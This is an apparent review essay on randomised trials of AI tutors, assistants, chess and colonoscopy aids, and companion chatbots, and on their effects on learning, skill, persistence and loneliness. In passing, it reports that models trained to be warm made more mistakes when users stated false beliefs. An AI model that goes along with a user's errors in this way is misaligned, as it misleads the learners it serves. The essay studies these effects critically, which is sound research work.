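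On the practice problems, pupils with only their books averaged 28 out of 100. GPT Base raised that by 14 points (48%) and GPT Tutor by 36 points (127%). On the exam, the pupils with books averaged 32, and those who had practised with GPT Base scored 5.4 points lower, a drop of 17% or about 0.2 SD. Those who had used GPT Tutor scored almost exactly the same as the pupils with books, and the margin of error allows a gain of at most about 0.08 SD. The guided tutor therefore removed nearly all the harm, but pupils learned little or nothing more with it than with their books.

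GPT Base more likely harmed pupils by letting them skip the work than by misleading them. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", and they copied arithmetic slips that most of them could have caught. GPT Base answered only about half the problems correctly, but if pupils had absorbed its faulty reasoning, they should have done worst on the exam questions that matched the problems where its reasoning was wrong. Bastani and colleagues found no sign of this. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so pupils who copied from them would get higher practice scores, but they would still be skipping the work.

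Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the solutions and gave students hints instead of revealing them, so the trial can't show how much the hints alone contributed. It provides even less evidence about human-likeness. GPT Tutor was also instructed to be encouraging, but the main difference was that it coached students while GPT Base gave them answers.

The pupils misjudged how the tutors had affected their learning, so both tutors would have done well in a satisfaction survey. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam, although they had not.

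### A tutor that pupils seldom used

Pupils benefit from a tutor's hints only if they ask for them. Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the non-profit Khan Academy, also asks guiding questions and withholds answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested it for two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils who were behind in mathematics already had daily catch-up sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In randomly chosen year groups, pupils spent these sessions on Khan Academy exercises, with Khanmigo available in one click. The other year groups kept their usual mixture of small-group teaching, worksheets and, in most schools, practice software without a chatbot.

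The programme raised scores on the district's regular mathematics test by about 0.06 SD per school year. The estimate was 0.02 in the first year and 0.08 in the second, when pupils practised more, though the difference between the years could be due to chance. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers a larger figure from the same study, 0.14 SD, which estimates the effect of a full year of participation. Many pupils caught up and left the sessions, so those in the programme attended for only about 60% of the second year's terms, and dividing that year's estimate of 0.084 by 0.6 gives 0.14. This calculation assumes that pupils who left kept no benefit from their earlier practice, so 0.14 is too high if they kept some.

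The chatbot may have contributed little to the gain, whichever figure is used. Pupils in the programme practised on Khan Academy for about half an hour a week, and the trial found a gain of 0.0072 SD per hour. An earlier study of the same exercises without Khanmigo, which Oreopoulos and Low use as a benchmark, found gains of 0.0047 SD per hour on average and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used their time best. The benchmark study was not randomised, but practice alone could plausibly account for the whole effect.

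Records from the second year show that pupils rarely wrote to the tutor. Almost all (96%) tried it, but the median pupil sent it nothing on two-thirds of the days she practised, and wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. About 39% of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and 24% were clicks on ready-made prompts. Only one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Some pupils made off-topic requests, such as for jokes or an essay on the history of pizza. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but there was no detectable change in how often pupils wrote.

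In the Brookings Institution commentary *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, Burns (2026) also expects pupils to admit confusion more readily to a machine that doesn't judge them. Some surely do, but embarrassment can't have been the only thing that stopped pupils in Tennessee from asking for help, since they had such a machine beside every exercise and mostly ignored it.

Younger children also made little use of an AI reading tutor. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials in which nearly half of the children working alone never opened the program, despite having time set aside for it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Having an adult sit with the children to keep them engaged, without teaching them, added one to four minutes a week, but the children's reading did not improve.

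A school with staff already in the room could still reasonably buy the Tennessee programme, though mainly for the exercises. It cost about $15 per pupil per year, whereas intensive human tutoring produces gains of 0.2 to 0.4 SD but costs several thousand dollars.

### The same exercises with and without AI

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) gave more than 6,000 pupils in one Tennessee district the same practice in order to isolate what an AI tutor adds. The researchers built a platform called NUMI with short videos, exercises and worked solutions, and randomly gave some pupils an AI tutor as well. Pupils without the tutor saw the worked solution when they made a mistake. Those with it might instead get a step-by-step walkthrough with questions to answer. They could also ask for help getting started, and would then choose between a correct first step and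 a tempting wrong one.

The researchers also randomly assigned some pupils to a mastery rule, which required three correct answers in a row before moving on. They reasoned that pupils who can skip problems have little reason to study a hint, and that having to solve the next problem alone would give them more. All pupils used the platform for one lesson and took a four-question test about a week later. Two of the questions covered a topic they had not practised.

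Among pupils without AI, the mastery rule raised the share who got three answers right in a row on the first exercise by 29 percentage points, but on its own it made no difference to results on the test a week later. Some of those pupils may have guessed correctly, and others may have understood the method and then forgotten it. A platform that reported "mastery" to teachers on this basis would have misled them.

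Among pupils under the mastery rule, the AI slowed work down but helped them learn from their mistakes. After a wrong answer, pupils with the AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right. They needed about one fewer attempt to reach a correct answer, but took nearly three minutes longer. A week later, 40% of them correctly answered the test question on the first exercise, compared with 37% of those without the AI. The two groups did equally well on the matching question from the topic they hadn't practised, so the AI group was probably not just trying harder.

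That difference of three points narrowly misses statistical significance and comes from one question in the most favourable part of the experiment. Pupils who could move on freely gained nothing measurable from the AI. Still, an ordinary lesson on the platform, without AI or the mastery rule, added only about four points on the same kind of question. If the result holds up, the AI nearly doubled the small benefit of one lesson. Pupils took the test unaided and after a delay, which makes it better evidence of learning than most studies of AI tutors offer.

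### Tutors and teachers in charge

AI tutoring has looked better where an adult made sure it helped at the right moment. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a report by Google and the education company Eedi, describes a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered either a prewritten hint or a text chat with a tutor. In some chats, a human tutor wrote every message. In others, LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted each message, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it.

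The tutors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts with no changes or almost none, and found five factual errors. When pupils tried the same question again, 65% got it right after a written hint, compared with 91% after a chat with a human tutor and 93% after a chat with LearnLM. The first question of the next unit was a stricter test, because it covered a new topic and pupils had to answer before getting any help. The success rates were 56% for pupils who had been given hints, 61% for those who had chatted with a human tutor and 66% for those who had chatted with LearnLM.

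When pupils moved on to a new topic, the advantage of a human tutor over a hint shrank from 26 points to about 5. LearnLM's advantage over a hint also shrank, from 28 points to 10, but was still substantial. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 points on the new topic, but the margin of error ran from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, so the lead may be due to chance. The tutors also rewrote or edited a quarter of LearnLM's messages, so the figures don't show how it would have performed alone.

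AI can also improve teaching by coaching the tutor. Oreopoulos and colleagues describe an American trial in which human tutors received live suggestions from a language model. Their pupils' rate of topic mastery was four percentage points higher, according to Oreopoulos and Low. The weakest and least experienced tutors gained most. With the suggestions, tutors asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers.

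*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and its partner Fab AI, reports on a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half of the classes used Guided Learning, a setting of Google's Gemini chatbot that favours questions over answers, in about half of their mathematics lessons. In these lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. An outside firm wrote and ran the tests. The classes with Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.49.

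*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the result, equates this gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The figure is high because pupils in poorer countries typically progress slowly. The gain would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile, which is still impressive for eight weeks. But the classes with Gemini also got a new lesson plan, with pair work and discussion, while teachers in the comparison classes had the same training but carried on with ordinary lessons. The trial therefore cannot separate the plan's effect from the AI's.

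Stronger pupils benefited more. The effect was 0.258 SD for a pupil who started at the average and grew by 0.195 SD for each SD above it, so it would be about 0.06 SD for a pupil who started one SD below. This is close to the effect in Tennessee, where everyone in the sessions had fallen behind. The trials differed in other ways too, including the teaching that the AI replaced, but the comparison is still a reason not to apply the average effect from Sierra Leone to struggling pupils anywhere.

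*AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared an AI tutor with a well-designed physics class in which students worked on problems together. As Oreopoulos and Low summarise it, Harvard undergraduates took one lesson each way, in random order, and learned about twice as much from the AI, judging by a test straight afterwards. The tutor was built for the course and, like GPT Tutor, had step-by-step solutions in its instructions. This is strong evidence that a carefully built tutor can beat good teaching over one lesson, for students who had already shown that they could study. The test did not measure how much they would remember at the end of term.

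### Pooled results

*LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold, 2026), a continually updated review of generative AI in mathematics teaching, combines such experiments. Its first version pooled 15 studies and found an average benefit of 0.31 SD, with an uncertainty interval from 0.06 to 0.58. This is larger than most of the classroom effects above, but the average covers very different uses of AI, including solving problems, tutoring and helping teachers plan.

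The average does not show how much of the benefit remains without the AI. Strohmaier and colleagues recorded what kind of test each study used, but they will not compare kinds until each has at least ten studies, so the first version gives no separate estimate for unaided or delayed tests. The results for GPT Base show why it matters whether students are tested with or without the AI.

A broader meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, compared studies by assessment method and length, among other features, and found no significant differences. This is weak reassurance, because comparing assessment methods is not the same as comparing tests with and without AI, and failing to find a difference among varied studies does not show that there is none.

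Stanford researchers who reviewed AI in schools were more cautious. According to Oreopoulos and colleagues, the review found that AI often improves pupils' work while they have access to it, but that evidence on independent learning and longer-run results is limited and mixed. The evidence on these outcomes is limited even though Stanford SCALE, a research repository, listed 166 randomised trials of AI in education in 2026.

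### Whether a tutor gains from seeming human

None of these trials compared a warm tutor with a plain one that gave the same hints. The evidence on persona is therefore indirect, and much of it suggests that the help matters more than the character offering it, since hints can work without a name, voice or sympathy. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. Those with ChatGPT's hints improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those with no help, and their gains did not differ significantly from those of people with human-written hints.

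LearnLM's ten-point advantage on new topics suggests that conversation may add something to hints. But the advantage could come from replies fitted to the pupil's own mistake, from the feeling of talking to someone, or from both. Oreopoulos and Low note that the platform presented the tutor as human even when an AI drafted the messages, so the trial can't show how pupils would have responded to a tutor they knew to be a machine. Pupils did learn at least as much when LearnLM wrote most of the words, which suggests that a human author isn't essential.

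The supervising tutors nevertheless thought that manner mattered. About a fifth of their edits changed LearnLM's tone or persona, affecting roughly one message in twenty. One tutor liked to greet returning pupils by name, which LearnLM could not do because it had no record of earlier chats. Another said that its emojis seemed "a bit fake" and that pupils noticed. More than twice as many edits changed the pace, usually because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience. Knowing when to stop is also a social skill, but it does not require a personality.

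*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026), a review of research on human-like tutors, concludes that pupils benefit when a tutor seems attuned to them but that excessive sociability can distract them and impair their performance. The warning about performance relies on earlier work. The paper's own data are YouTube comments, which can show how viewers talk about AI but not what they learned.

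Seeming human might help an AI tutor most by getting pupils to use it at all. In the six-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, people sent more messages to the most human-like chatbot. Oreopoulos and Low suggest that voice, humour or a memory of the pupil might engage children who ignored Khanmigo, but they did not test this, and other findings give reason to doubt it. In the British trial of friendly chatbots, the extra engagement had mostly worn off after twenty sessions. Even a real adult did little to get children to use the AI reading tutor.

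Warmth also poses a particular risk in a tutor. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm made more mistakes, especially when the user had stated a false belief, and pupils who need tutoring have false beliefs about topics such as fractions or slopes. Giving the tutor correct solutions, as Bastani and colleagues did, might protect against these mistakes. The evidence so far supports schools choosing a tutor with better hints over a more charming one.

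### Higher scores and self-directed learning

A pupil who can solve equations alone has gained a lasting ability, and so some agency. But she may still lack what psychologists call self-regulation, the ability to manage her own learning by setting goals, noticing what she hasn't understood, and deciding when to ask for help and when to keep trying. An AI tutor could raise her mathematics score while doing all of this for her.

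The trials provide a little evidence about self-regulation, most of it discouraging. GPT Tutor's pupils overestimated how well they had done, so they had not learned to judge their own understanding. Pupils in Tennessee rarely sought help after a mistake. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, Ghahramani reports that requests for solutions fell from 25% of pupils' questions in the first week to 10% in the last, while questions aimed at building skills rose from 68% to 90%. He takes this as proof that pupils wanted to understand. But they might have stopped asking for solutions because they noticed that Gemini almost never gives them. If so, the drop doesn't show how they would use a chatbot that does.

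Some projects aim at self-regulation directly. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes an AI mentor for disadvantaged pupils that is not allowed to give answers and must instead ask about strategy and reflection. The researchers conclude that this kind of mentor can help pupils regulate their learning, but they call for longer follow-up and for tests in other schools and subjects. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Valdes Aspillaga, 2026), a registered trial in India, also describes Guided Learning as supporting metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, though the only outcome named in the trial's title is mathematics scores.

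A guided tutor also protects pupils' later ability by overriding what they want now. GPT Tutor had instructions to ignore any attempt to change its rules. One of the British tutors recalled pupils who had found the answer, were asked another question about how they got it, and replied, "Can I go now?" Schools routinely overrule children in this way, usually with good reason. The case of the woman retaking her mathematics exam is different because she herself told the chatbot not to give her solutions. She was already regulating her own learning, and the chatbot helped her keep to her decision.

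Higher scores with a tutor that withholds answers can't show whether pupils would choose hints over answers themselves. After a term of guided tutoring, researchers could test this by giving pupils a chatbot that will provide either, and counting how many ask for hints when an exam is coming and nobody requires them to.

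## Experiments on skill and persistence after AI help ends

Most people who use AI use an ordinary assistant that answers whatever they ask, not a guided tutor. To test how this kind of assistant affects people after they stop using it, researchers randomly assign people to do a set of tasks with or without AI. They then give everyone the same new tasks without AI. If the people who had AI do worse than the others, the help has left them less able, or less willing, to work alone.

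A lower score does not always mean that someone has lost an ability. She may simply have missed practice that the others got.

### Fractions with and without a chatbot

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three such experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In one, 354 people worked on fraction problems that ranged from 3/5 + 1/4 to three-step calculations. Some had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so people could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and neither skips nor mistakes affected their pay.

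On those last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and skipped 20%. People who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

Liu and colleagues point out that part of that gap may come from how they screened participants. To make sure everyone could do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Someone who couldn't do fractions would usually fail this test when working alone but could pass it by copying from the AI. After all exclusions, the group without AI shrank by 26% and the AI group by only 3%, so the AI group probably kept weak participants like those dropped from the other group.

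This could account for nearly the whole difference. Suppose that 24% of the remaining AI group could not do fractions and solved one problem in ten, while the rest matched the 74% average of the people without AI. The group's average would then be 0.76 × 74 + 0.24 × 10 = 59%, even if the AI had harmed nobody.

The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 667 people and added a pretest of three easy problems, which everyone did without AI. This time they dropped people who solved none of the three, and both groups shrank by about 12%. They also gave the people without AI a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the final problems, so that both groups lost something. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the others 77%, narrowing the gap from 17 points to 6. The smaller gap is 0.2 SD, about the same as the harm from the plain chatbot in the Turkish school trial.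 The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could be due to chance.

In the remaining experiment, 201 people answered questions about pairs of short texts, such as how the author of one would respond to the other. One group had GPT-5 for the first five questions, and the other did not. Both groups then answered three more questions without AI. The group that had started with GPT-5 got 76% right and skipped 8%, while the other group got 89% right and skipped 1%. Any answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip.

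In all three experiments, people who had used AI scored lower once the help ended. The evidence that they also persisted less is weaker, because the largest experiment found no clear difference in how often people skipped problems. The fractions experiments counted skipped problems as wrong, so up to about half of the gap in solved problems may come from people who didn't try.

A few minutes of reduced effort would be a much smaller loss than a decline in ability. A comment under Glessmer's blog post *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026) objects that online workers on a flat fee of about $3 had little reason to make an effort once the AI was removed. The people without AI got the same fee, so pay alone can't explain the difference. But only the AI group had just gone from instant answers to working unaided, and Liu and colleagues suggest that after seeing problems solved in seconds,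 people may feel that ordinary work takes too long. They tested everyone immediately, so their results don't show whether that feeling lasts until the next day.

People may also use AI more carefully when they know that a test is coming. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) gave British adults similar fraction problems and warned them about the unaided test. The assistant gave full answers only when explicitly asked, and in the group whose assistant had no extra features, only 39% of people ever asked. This group got 62% of the test right, compared with 65% for people without AI. With about 140 people in each group, this gap could easily be due to chance.

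### Answers and hints

In the 667-person experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. Those people solved 65% of the final problems. People who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI, and skipped fewer problems than those who had asked for answers. The loss therefore seems limited to the people who asked for answers.

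But people chose for themselves what to ask for, so those who asked for answers may have been less able or less interested from the start. The 37 people who reported not using the AI at all had much the same practice as people who never had access to it, yet they solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those without access. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though this didn't show on the easy pretest.

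Experiments that randomly steer people towards one kind of use avoid this problem. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) identified six such experiments. Each pushed some learners to use an AI to support their own thinking, for example through a tutoring prompt, written advice or compulsory note-taking. In four, including the Turkish trial, these learners later scored between 0.13 and 0.78 SD higher on tests than learners who could use the same AI more freely. The other two found no clear difference. The pattern that Liu and colleagues observed therefore probably does reflect how people use AI, though the effect may be smaller than their figures suggest.

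In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) asked 124 American graduates to put six objects in order from a set of clues. Some could give up a fraction of a bonus point to have a simulated AI reveal where one object belonged, and the researchers varied the size of that fraction. After the help ended, all groups were equally accurate, but people who could previously get help for the smallest fraction took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who never had help. Those who had worked longer on their own before asking for help improved more. Once the researchers accounted for this, how often people asked made no difference.

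### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested people who learn as part of their job. The 52 programmers wrote Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half of them had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

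The AI group scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or 0.74 SD, and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings to see how people used the assistant. Four programmers had it write all the code. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven asked it only about concepts, and they averaged 22 minutes and 65%. Two had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. These groups are too small to show which habit is best, but the results suggest that people can still learn when an AI writes the code.

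The researchers had told everyone to finish as quickly as possible, which does little to encourage study, but many workplaces do the same. Participants at least had to write out their requests to the assistant, a 2024 chatbot. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents, which write whole programs with little discussion.

### When AI improved unaided results

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite effect when learning was the stated goal. They gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT. These students scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56%, on a test without AI straight afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 SD), though that difference was not quite statistically significant.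 More students in the ChatGPT group broke the rules during the first test, which may have inflated the 7.2-point gap, but nobody broke them during the test a week later.

Students most often asked ChatGPT to explain something, and those with access spent less of their time writing and more of it reading. The 9% of users who had it do the work handed in much better essays than students without AI, but the advantage was gone when they wrote without AI a week later.

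The difference from the fractions experiments makes sense, because asking how carbon capture works teaches part of what the test covers, whereas asking for the answer to a fraction problem skips the practice. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 SD, although many studies in this field test purpose-built tutors rather than an ordinary chatbot. Access to AI therefore does not reliably weaken unaided performance, but the danger is greatest when the AI can do exactly the work that the person needs to practise.

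### A chess trainer with a tempting button

A 12-week chess experiment tested what happens when people can get that kind of help at any moment. Stefanos Poulidis ran it with Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, two of the researchers behind the Turkish trial. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes how more than 200 chess club members played against a program that alerted them when a position contained an especially good move and, after they moved, told them whether they had found it. A randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move on demand.

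Players without the button improved by 64%, and players with it by 30%. Both groups had AI, so the result compares two ways of giving help and does not show that the button left anyone worse off than no training. According to Glessmer, both groups learned more than club members who did not take part, though the nonparticipants may have been less motivated.

INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that requests for AI help rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last. Players who could request help completed 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing fewer would have reduced it from 64% to about 49%, so more than half of the shortfall must have another cause. The harm came from requests in positions that were hard but within the player's reach, while requests in trivial or hopeless positions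 made little difference.

The players knew that relying on the button would not help them later. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* quotes one who told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on". Both strong and weak players overused the button. Motivated players lost less from having it, but they still learned less than they would have without it. The difference between the groups persisted in tests weeks after the training ended.

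This is the clearest loss of agency in these experiments. The players wanted to improve and knew that the button would get in the way, but they pressed it more and more. Some may also have wanted to rank higher on the platform's leaderboard. But when the researchers asked players with the button which kind of training they would choose in future, the most common answer, at 40%, was no tips at all.

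*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) presents a mathematical model of junior researchers in which self-control takes effort, so a tempting AI option can make a researcher worse off even if she never uses it. Under some conditions, however, AI in the same model leads people to acquire more skill. Losing the AI button might increase the agency of a player who wants to improve, although it leaves her with fewer options.

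### Doctors' detection rates after using AI

Colonoscopy provides evidence about skills that people already have. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that in 1,443 such examinations by 19 experienced doctors, the share in which they found at least one adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

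The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors whose centres did not use the software over the same months. According to the review, a change in the patients, the season or a longer trend could also explain the fall.

A larger Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, which was no real improvement on their original rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between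 patients.

This makes lasting harm less likely but does not rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five points, close to the Polish figure. The less experienced doctors might also have improved with practice over those months, so a flat result could hide some loss. Pedersen and colleagues also put every doctor through the three periods in the same order instead of randomising it.

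The two studies also differed in whether doctors still had access to AI. In Poland, doctors used it in some examinations but not others, while in Norway the researchers had removed it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the software is gone. That would ease concern about permanent damage, but it would be less reassuring for a patient whose doctor uses AI only on some days.

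### Duration and human-likeness

Most of the randomised experiments tested people within minutes of taking the AI away. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that results like those of Shen and Tamkin do not establish durable skill loss, and it cites another study that found no later harm. Among the studies here, the chess experiment is the main one that tested people later. Barcaui (2025) also did so in *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch*, giving students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied with or without ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues report that the students who had used ChatGPT did worse. Neither the chess result nor Barcaui's shows what years of daily use would do.

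None of these experiments varied how human-like the AI was. Liu and colleagues compared a chatbot with no chatbot, and the chess experiment compared two ways of giving help. The chess button had no name or voice and showed no feeling, but players still came to rely on it against their own wishes. The colonoscopy software only draws boxes and makes a sound. People can evidently become over-reliant on a machine that does not resemble a person. A friendlier AI might worsen this by making it more pleasant to ask for the answer, or it might encourage people to keep trying.

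### When a lost skill is a loss of agency

Sharma and colleagues argued that losing a skill need not disempower anyone, but Guest's example of a child with a calculator illustrates that some skills are needed to learn others. A child who never learns fractions will struggle with algebra and may lose the choice of careers that require it. For the doctors, the effect of losing skill depends on whether the software is always available. A doctor who misses more growths without it is less able to do what she intends whenever it is switched off, and the missed growths can harm her patients.

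The effect on programmers is harder to judge because they may gain one ability while losing another. Programmers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they read documentation and learned new languages less. But in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri et al., 2026), when 331 developers at Microsoft were asked what AI had made possible for them, 37% described work they couldn't do before. Someone who can now build an app she could never have written has more power to act on her aims, even if her knowledge of the programming language is shallow.

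Someone who builds an app with AI still has to know whether it works. In its summary of the Trio experiment, Anthropic argues that people will need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI, and the AI group fell furthest behind at finding errors. A programmer who can't find errors has to trust the AI, so she can do more but is less able to judge the result. Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) thought that learning with AI tended to be shallower, and one said it sometimes felt as if "without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well".

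Losing persistence would be more serious than losing any of these skills, because people need persistence to learn all of them. Someone who has forgotten how to divide fractions can relearn it in an afternoon if she is still willing to put in the time.

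## Trials of AI companionship, therapy and personal advice

Trials of AI companions and therapy chatbots mostly measure how lonely, sad or anxious people say they feel. These ratings don't measure agency, since a lonely person may still make all his own decisions. Researchers can test whether someone can divide fractions without a chatbot, but they have no comparable test of how well someone manages their emotional life.

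It is easier to infer a gain in agency from a fall in depression than from a fall in loneliness. Depression makes it hard to concentrate, plan and start things, so a treatment that relieves it probably restores some ability to act. To confirm that, researchers would have to show that patients did more of what they wanted to do, and continued after they stopped using the chatbot. But a woman may feel less lonely because she has found a friend or because a chatbot has made her stop looking for one, and her questionnaire score could be the same in both cases.

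### Short-term relief from loneliness

Companion chatbots make people feel less lonely for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) measured people's loneliness just before and after they talked to an AI companion, talked to another person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. The companion helped about as much as the person did, and more than the videos. People had expected it to help less than it did. In another experiment, a companion consistently reduced loneliness over a week.

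One of their experiments compared an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a basic chatbot that could do only a few tasks. The companion reduced loneliness partly by handling the conversation well, but mainly by making people feel heard. So a human-like manner seems to affect how people feel straight after a conversation. It may matter less later on, since the month-long British trial found no difference in loneliness between users of friendly and distant chatbots.

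The relief may not add up over time either. Psychologists at the University of British Columbia (UBC) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a fellow student they did not know, chatting with a supportive bot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another student were less lonely afterwards. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% in each of the other two groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. In the short term, students did feel less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal.

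Sam expressed more empathy than the students, but people were more likely to return empathy to another student than to Sam. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. A simpler possibility is that people who text a classmate for two weeks may become friends.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) raises two objections to the comparison. The paired students had already met briefly in person, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Both could have biased the result towards the human partner, but neither explains why Sam did no better than a one-sentence journal. A better reason for caution is that first-year students live among hundreds of potential friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks AI companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly.

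### Three weeks with Replika

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people recruited online either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof. About 15% dropped out, in similar numbers from each group.

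The two groups did not differ in loneliness, reported effects on their relationships, or social health, as measured by a questionnaire about friends, family and belonging. With about 78 people left in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 SD or larger. The result therefore makes a large benefit or harm unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

After one week and after two, Replika users reported a stronger wish than the game players for company, support or someone to talk to (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale in the first week), but the difference had gone by the end of the trial. A stronger wish for company might lead people to see their friends, or it might mean that Replika had left them unsatisfied, and the trial doesn't show which.

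Guingrich and Graziano also tested whether anthropomorphism helps explain the social effects of using a chatbot. They expected people who wanted company to see more human qualities in Replika, and expected that seeing those qualities would increase its effect on their dealings with other people. The first link had a strength of 0.54 and the second 0.30. Their product, 0.16, is a little over half of the total association (0.29) between wanting company and reporting a social effect. Loneliness did not predict anthropomorphism.

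The conclusion that anthropomorphism is a key mechanism goes further than this evidence. The study did not vary how human-like Replika was, so it can't show whether anthropomorphism caused anything. The first link appeared only for the chatbot, but the second also appeared for the word games. Players who credited the games with mental qualities reported more effect on their social lives, and this link was almost the same strength (0.31) as for Replika. Seeing a mind in a word game is unlikely to affect anyone's friendships, so the second link may mostly show that some people give high ratings to whatever a survey asks about.

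The measure of social effects is also weak, consisting of two questions about how harmful or helpful the activity had been for people's social interactions and their relationships with family and friends. Guingrich and Graziano call the finding a possible cause for concern, but people who anthropomorphised Replika more tended to describe its effects as helpful. On the full questionnaire about social health, anthropomorphism made no detectable difference.

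### Two weeks without AI assistants

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how everyday, mostly practical use of AI affects people's social lives. The researchers randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

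Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks. This small effect would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. They also reported more support from others and more contact in person. They had more social interactions each day, and that gap widened over the two weeks. They did not spend noticeably more or less time working, and their mood did not improve.

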